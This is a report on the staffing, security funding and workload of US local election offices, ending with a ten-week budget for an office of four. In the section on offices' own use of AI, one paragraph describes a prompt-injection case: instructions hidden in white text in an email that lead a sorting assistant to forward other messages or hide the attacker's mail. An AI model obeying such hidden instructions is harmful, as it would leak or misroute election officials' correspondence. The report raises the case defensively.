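Low pay is an old problem for election officials. McLaughlin and Handy, whose team visited election offices in 17 states during the 2024 campaign, report in *The HR of Democracy* (2026) that local election officials earn $50,000 on average, while the median for executive jobs in local government is $70,000. Average pay is usually higher than median pay, so the gap between the two medians is probably a little wider. In small places the official may get a stipend with no health insurance or pension. ABC 17 News reports that officials told researchers low pay, stress and scrutiny also make it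 hard to hire staff.

Fear also contributes to turnover. In 2024, 14 percent of officials had considered leaving in the past year because of safety concerns, and nearly half knew someone who had left partly for that reason, according to Portland State University's *How Are The Stewards of Democracy Doing?*. The second figure can't be converted into a departure rate, because many officials in one state may be thinking of the same colleague.

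Issue One found that 80 percent of counties where the 2020 presidential margin was 5 points or less had lost a chief official, compared with 40 percent of counties where the margin exceeded 50 points. This is consistent with hostility driving officials out, but large counties also had more turnover than small ones, and Issue One didn't separate the effect of a close race from the effect of county size. About 76 percent of those who left did so voluntarily, a category that would include both officials who fled abuse and those who retired for unrelated reasons.

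The survey evidence comes mostly from the Elections & Voting Information Center (EVIC), which Gronke and Manson run. EVIC's *From Scarcity to Safety* reports that officials who feared for their safety were more likely to intend to leave, and that those with adequate resources were less likely to. EVIC's *Declining Job Satisfaction Among Local Election Administrators* reports that an official who had not been harassed but had the largest increase in workload was more likely to be very satisfied with the job than a harassed official whose workload hadn't grown.

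Job satisfaction is an imperfect predictor of who leaves, though. It fell furthest and stayed lowest in the smallest jurisdictions, yet small jurisdictions lose fewer chief officials than large ones. Some clerks in small jurisdictions may have no other job options nearby, or may see elections as a minor part of their work.

Ferrer's *The Effect of Workload on Public Official Retention* used actual departures to test whether heavier workloads lead officials to leave. Between 2014 and 2020, officials who had to run more elections were no more likely to leave. This is a good test of the effect of the number of election days, but it does not cover hours spent on threats or records requests, most of which came later. Ferrer suggests that pay and the political environment may matter more, but the study did not test this.

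Hardly anyone has measured whether this turnover makes elections worse. Many new chief officials were deputies or had worked in another election office, and those who take over large jurisdictions usually have substantial experience. Researchers have studied poll workers for longer, but Hostetter and Atkeson (2026) note that there has been little work on how experience affects the running of a polling place.

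Individual cases give mixed evidence on whether staff turnover leads to errors. Pinal County, Arizona, lost four elections directors in about four years. In 2022 it had a ballot-printing error in one election and mistakes in the certified results of the next, but the director in charge of the second election had almost ten years' experience as the county's recorder. The elections department then moved under a new recorder, who ran the 2024 elections without major problems.

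### What federal help has gone

Until 2025, a small office could get a lot of expert help for free. CISA carried out more than 700 cybersecurity assessments and 1,300 physical security assessments for local election jurisdictions in 2023 and 2024, according to the *Written Statement of Lawrence D. Norden* (2026), testimony to a forum of House Democrats. CISA also paid for the Elections Infrastructure Information Sharing and Analysis Center (EI-ISAC), a network that monitored members' systems and passed warnings between election offices, so a clerk who received an odd email could learn that clerks in other states had received it too.

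CISA eliminated its election security advisers and stopped funding the centre in 2025. The administration also disbanded the FBI's task force on foreign influence and the intelligence agencies' centre on the same subject. The White House justified its 2025 budget proposals by saying that CISA's work against false claims online had become censorship. Whether or not that complaint is fair, it doesn't apply to checking a county's locks and servers.

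Congress disagreed with the cuts. Its 2026 funding law gave CISA $39.61 million to continue the election programme, including advisers in every region and the EI-ISAC, according to a June letter from the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026). None of the money had reached the EI-ISAC by early September, according to a letter published by Senator Padilla's office (2026). Both letters come from the opposition party, but the appropriation is a matter of public record.

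The administration's fiscal 2027 budget request would end CISA's election security programme. Press reports differ widely on the size of the overall cut to CISA, mainly because some count every programme it would lose. Nextgov's *Trump proposes cutting CISA election security program in FY27 budget* (2026) reports about $700 million in eliminated programmes but a net reduction of about $360 million after transfers. Cybersecurity Dive, a trade publication, puts the net cut at $386 million and 867 positions. Congress rejected a similar request a year earlier.

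CISA offered some help again in September 2026. *Renewed CISA support comes too late for midterm prep* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that Arizona still planned to accept the help on election day, but that officials thought relationships had weakened and smaller jurisdictions had been left with fewer resources. The day before the election, the New York Times expected the agency to be "largely absent" (cited in Political Wire, *CISA Retreats From Election Security Ahead of Midterms*, 2026). In earlier elections, the agency had run a war room that exchanged information with states and updated reporters every few hours.

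Restoring the money may not restore officials' trust in CISA. In June 2025 hackers replaced candidates' photographs on an Arizona state website with pictures of Ayatollah Khomeini. Secretary of State Adrian Fontes delayed telling CISA because his office had "lost confidence" that the agency would cooperate in good faith. His caution is understandable, but an earlier warning could have helped other states.

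### What has replaced it

In the Brennan Center's *Local Election Officials Survey* (2026), 75 percent of officials said their state or local government had provided no additional resources to address the federal cuts. Some of their offices may not have lost anything, since some township clerks had probably never used the federal services. Norden's testimony gives a more direct figure from the same survey, in which only 6 percent said the state and local response had fully made up for the loss.

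Replacements exist, but they are uneven. At least 13 states have bought statewide memberships in the MS-ISAC, a sister network for all kinds of government bodies, so their election offices can use its services. Former CISA staff helped set up the Election Security Exchange, which sends out free analysis and advice. At least ten states share cyber intelligence directly through a joint operations centre. Georgia's emergency management agency scans election offices' networks, and officials in Florida and Michigan hold rehearsals with universities and nonprofits.

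A clerk's access to help therefore depends on her state. No state can collect foreign intelligence, which matters more as AI makes it easier for foreign operatives to produce and spread deceptive messages. DiMolfetta (2026) reported this concern about AI from federal, state and industry sources in *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier*.

Private money once filled some funding gaps. In 2020 the Center for Tech and Civic Life, a nonprofit, gave roughly $350 million to nearly 2,500 election offices. Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan donated most of the money. Republicans objected that the grants favoured Democratic cities, and the nonprofit answered that any office could apply. More than two dozen states have since banned or restricted private grants for elections.

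The objection to private grants is reasonable whichever party benefits, because a donor who pays for extra staff in some counties could affect how easily people vote there. But a ban doesn't help an office that was already short of money. Pennsylvania dealt with this in 2022 by combining its ban with $45 million a year in state grants to counties.

Bans also vary in what they cover. Wisconsin's 2024 constitutional amendment limits who may perform election tasks as well as who may pay for them. A clerk in a state with a ban should ask the county's lawyer before accepting a university's free rehearsal or a company's donated software.

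### What the staffing measures cost

*Retention pay* is the obvious remedy, but nobody seems to have tested it on election officials. In an office of four who each earn $50,000, a 10 percent rise costs $20,000 a year, or $80,000 over four years. If replacing a worker costs half a year's pay, or $25,000, the rise would have to prevent more than three departures in four years to pay for itself. At the national rate for chief officials, an office of four would lose only one or two people in that time. Savings on recruitment would therefore not cover the rise, so better work and easier hiring would have to justify it.

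One-off bonuses are cheaper but can reward the wrong thing, as when Pinal County's director received $25,000 in 2022 despite the errors in that year's election. Correcting job descriptions is a more durable way to raise pay. In Clackamas County, Oregon, the clerk documented that her staff met the criteria for a higher-paid grade, and the county moved them to it. McLaughlin and Handy warn that a full pay study can take a year, and that comparing election offices with each other may only confirm that they all pay badly.

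Time off may matter as much as pay, since a raise doesn't help an overworked official take a week off. Governing, a magazine on state and local government, quotes a Brennan Center consultant about an official who ran four elections a year and had built up two and a half years of unused holiday.

*Pooled regional staff* could provide cover, but neighbouring counties all need help on the same days. A regional pool works best for jobs that can move to a quiet month, such as data-broker requests or training. At the peak, an office does better to borrow from departments that are busy at other times of year. In Ada County, Idaho, another division of the clerk's office lends trained workers to the elections office under a formal arrangement, and eight of them now form a support pool. The records team received an extra $1 an hour, about $2,100 a year for a full-time worker. The county considers the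 arrangement a success, though this is one office's account and the lending division's own work may suffer.

Arizona has paid students and recent graduates a $15,000 fellowship stipend to work in county election offices for five months, or about $17 an hour for full-time work. Issue One reports that researchers found the fellowship eased staff shortages and made young adults more interested in election work. It is too early to know how many will stay.

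A *shared records officer* is a sensible idea that has so far gone largely unstudied. If the post costs $75,000 a year including benefits, five counties could each pay $15,000 for one day of work a week. The saving would be largest in a template campaign, when the officer could read the law once and draft one reply for all five counties. The officer would still need a clerk in each county to find the records, and state law may make that clerk personally responsible for the answer.

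*Legal defence* is free to officials through the Election Official Legal Defense Network, which the Center for Election Innovation & Research set up in 2021 to match them with volunteer lawyers. County attorneys usually defend staff who are sued over their work, but may not represent a clerk who is in dispute with the county board or under federal investigation. Nobody has published an evaluation of whether legal help keeps officials in their jobs. An office can find out in advance what the county's insurance does and does not cover.

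Congress gave the states $380 million for election security in 2018 and $425 million in 2020, but only $55 million in 2024 and $15 million in 2025. Split equally among the 6,461 jurisdictions in the federal survey, the 2025 money would come to about $2,300 each. Durham County, North Carolina, has installed bulletproof glass, ballistic doors, panic buttons and a separate exhaust system for its mailroom, which would cost far more. The evidence for such equipment comes from general experience with building security, not from comparing election offices. A small office would probably get more from asking the sheriff to inspect the building and then fixing the cheapest faults first.

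*Rehearsals and police liaison* take staff time but little money. The Election Assistance Commission offers exercise cards that an office can use in a team meeting or poll worker training. There is little evidence that rehearsals work, though participants in a 2023 Arizona exercise learned to verify calls. Most offices already talk to the local police, but only 6 percent of officials told the Brennan Center (2025) that they had coordinated with federal law enforcement.

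### Offices' own use of AI

Some election offices are trying to save time with AI, even though it also adds to their work. In the 2026 Brennan Center survey, 16 percent of officials said they used AI for their job, twice the share of a year earlier, most often to draft social media posts and press releases and to make graphics. The true share may be higher. *Learning Curve*, from Arizona State University's AI & Elections Clinic, which helps election offices judge these tools, points out that ordinary office software has been quietly gaining AI features, so a clerk may use them without thinking of it as using AI.

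Nineteen percent of officials had been approached by companies selling AI products, more than the share who used any. Forty-six percent wanted government guidance on AI, and 19 percent did not.

Ohio's EVA, a reference assistant for the state's election offices, is one cautious example. It draws only on official election materials and has no access to the open internet, according to *EVA* (2026), a presentation published by the National Association of Secretaries of State. Staff must verify its answers, and legal questions go to a lawyer. Restricting its sources should make it less likely to produce invented rules, but it can still give a wrong answer from a correct manual or rely on one that new legislation has made outdated.

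Drafting is the safest use of AI tools, if someone checks every date, address and legal claim against the original. A chatbot that gives last year's deadline for returning a ballot can do as much harm as a hostile account. Staff also need to know which tools they may use with voters' details or threat reports, and that their prompts and drafts may count as public records.

Sorting is riskier when the software reads messages from strangers. An attacker can hide instructions in an email, perhaps in white text on a white background, to make the assistant forward other messages or file the attacker's email as spam. The assistant should therefore be able to suggest labels but not to send or delete anything. A person should also read the messages it marks as harmless, because software that doesn't have the clerk's address may miss a veiled threat that mentions the clerk's street.

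Redaction software saves less time than it seems to. Suppose a records request covers 2,000 pages containing 400 details that the law protects, and the software finds 98 percent of them. Staff still have to read every page to find the eight it missed, which takes about 33 hours at a minute a page, so the software saves only the time they would have spent marking the other 392.

Nobody seems to have measured the time AI saves election offices or the errors it introduces, so the budget below counts no savings from it.

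### Ten weeks in an office of four

Suppose a county with 50,000 registered voters has four full-time election staff. Most offices are smaller, since 56 percent of chief officials serve 5,000 voters or fewer, mostly on their own. The ten weeks begin seven weeks before a November election and end with certification three weeks after it.

The four work 50 hours a week each, 2,000 hours in all. Ordinary election work, such as mail ballots, testing and training, takes 1,800 of those hours, leaving 200 for everything described in the earlier sections. These figures and those in the table are illustrative estimates.

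| Task | Hours if staff do it all as it arrives | What the office changes | Hours left for the four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove home addresses from the web | 16 | Does it in the summer | 0 |
| Meet the police and rehearse | 12 | Does it in the summer, with a one-hour refresher | 4 |
| Receive, save and sort threats | 30 | Shares the job with the sheriff's office | 15 |
| Confirm doubtful calls, including an election-day desk | 26 | Borrows county staff for the desk | 12 |
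| Search for copied websites and accounts | 12 | Asks county IT to do the searches | 2 |
| Log and check claims of fraud | 40 | Nothing, because staff must do this themselves | 40 |
| Save and hash camera footage | 20 | Asks county IT to supply one of the two people | 10 |
| Answer ordinary records requests | 60 | Uses a shared records officer | 15 |
| Answer 60 identical records requests | 180 | Groups them and publishes one answer | 9 |
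| Review a bulk challenge to 600 voters | 300 | Sorts the list against its own data first | 60 |
| Prepare and support the audit | 40 | Borrows county staff to help fetch ballots | 25 |
| Prepare the canvass board's papers | 16 | Asks the county attorney to write the memo | 12 |
| Publish records and explanations | 20 | Prepares most of them in the summer | 8 |
| **Total** | **772** | | **212** |

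Without the changes, the office would need almost four times the hours it has. Even if nobody sent the 60 requests or the bulk challenge, the other tasks would take 292 hours, 92 more than the office has.

Working 60 hours each would add 400 hours and still leave the office short, and McLaughlin and Handy warn that long overtime early in the season is a sign of errors to come. In EVIC's 2024 survey (EVIC, 2025), one chief official in eight reported working more than 60 hours a week on elections at the peak, although the median was 30 because so many officials serve tiny places.

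Most of the hours can be saved without spending money. Grouping the duplicate requests and sorting the challenged names removes 411 hours, moving work to the summer removes 36, and other people take on 113. The estimate for the bulk challenge assumes that staff can settle 500 of the 600 names from the office's records in ten hours and will need half an hour for each of the remaining 100. If state law requires a hearing for every challenged voter, most of the saving on the bulk challenge disappears and the county will need temporary staff.

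The revised plan is still 12 hours over, so the office has to cut some work. The best work to cut is public replies to false posts that few people have seen, followed by any special analysis that a requester wants but the law doesn't require. The office can also do without a paid AI detector or training in spotting fakes by eye, since neither would settle whether a clip is real.

A plan that leaves no spare staff time will fail in the first bad week, so the clerk should also ask the county for money. A temporary worker for 30 hours a week over the ten weeks would cost about $6,500, at $20 an hour plus payroll taxes. Even if training and supervision took up half the hours gained, that would free 150 hours. The county's share of a records officer would cost $15,000 a year, and security keys and a data-removal service perhaps another $900. The total, $22,400, is a little more than the 10 percent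 pay rise would cost.

If the county will pay for only one of these, the temporary worker would free the most hours during the election. The records officer would save only 45 hours in the ten weeks but would also work the rest of the year. More than one in five officials told the Brennan Center that they had been denied a budget request, so the clerk should bring the table to the meeting and ask the commissioners which tasks they want the office to stop doing.

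The biggest risk to the plan is losing one of the four staff members. If each is as likely to leave as chief officials are nationally, the chance of losing at least one in a given year is about 41 percent. A resignation at the start of the ten weeks would remove 500 hours, more than the office could recover by cutting every task in the right-hand column. The best protection is to train a county worker over the summer who has helped at earlier elections and can step in the same week.
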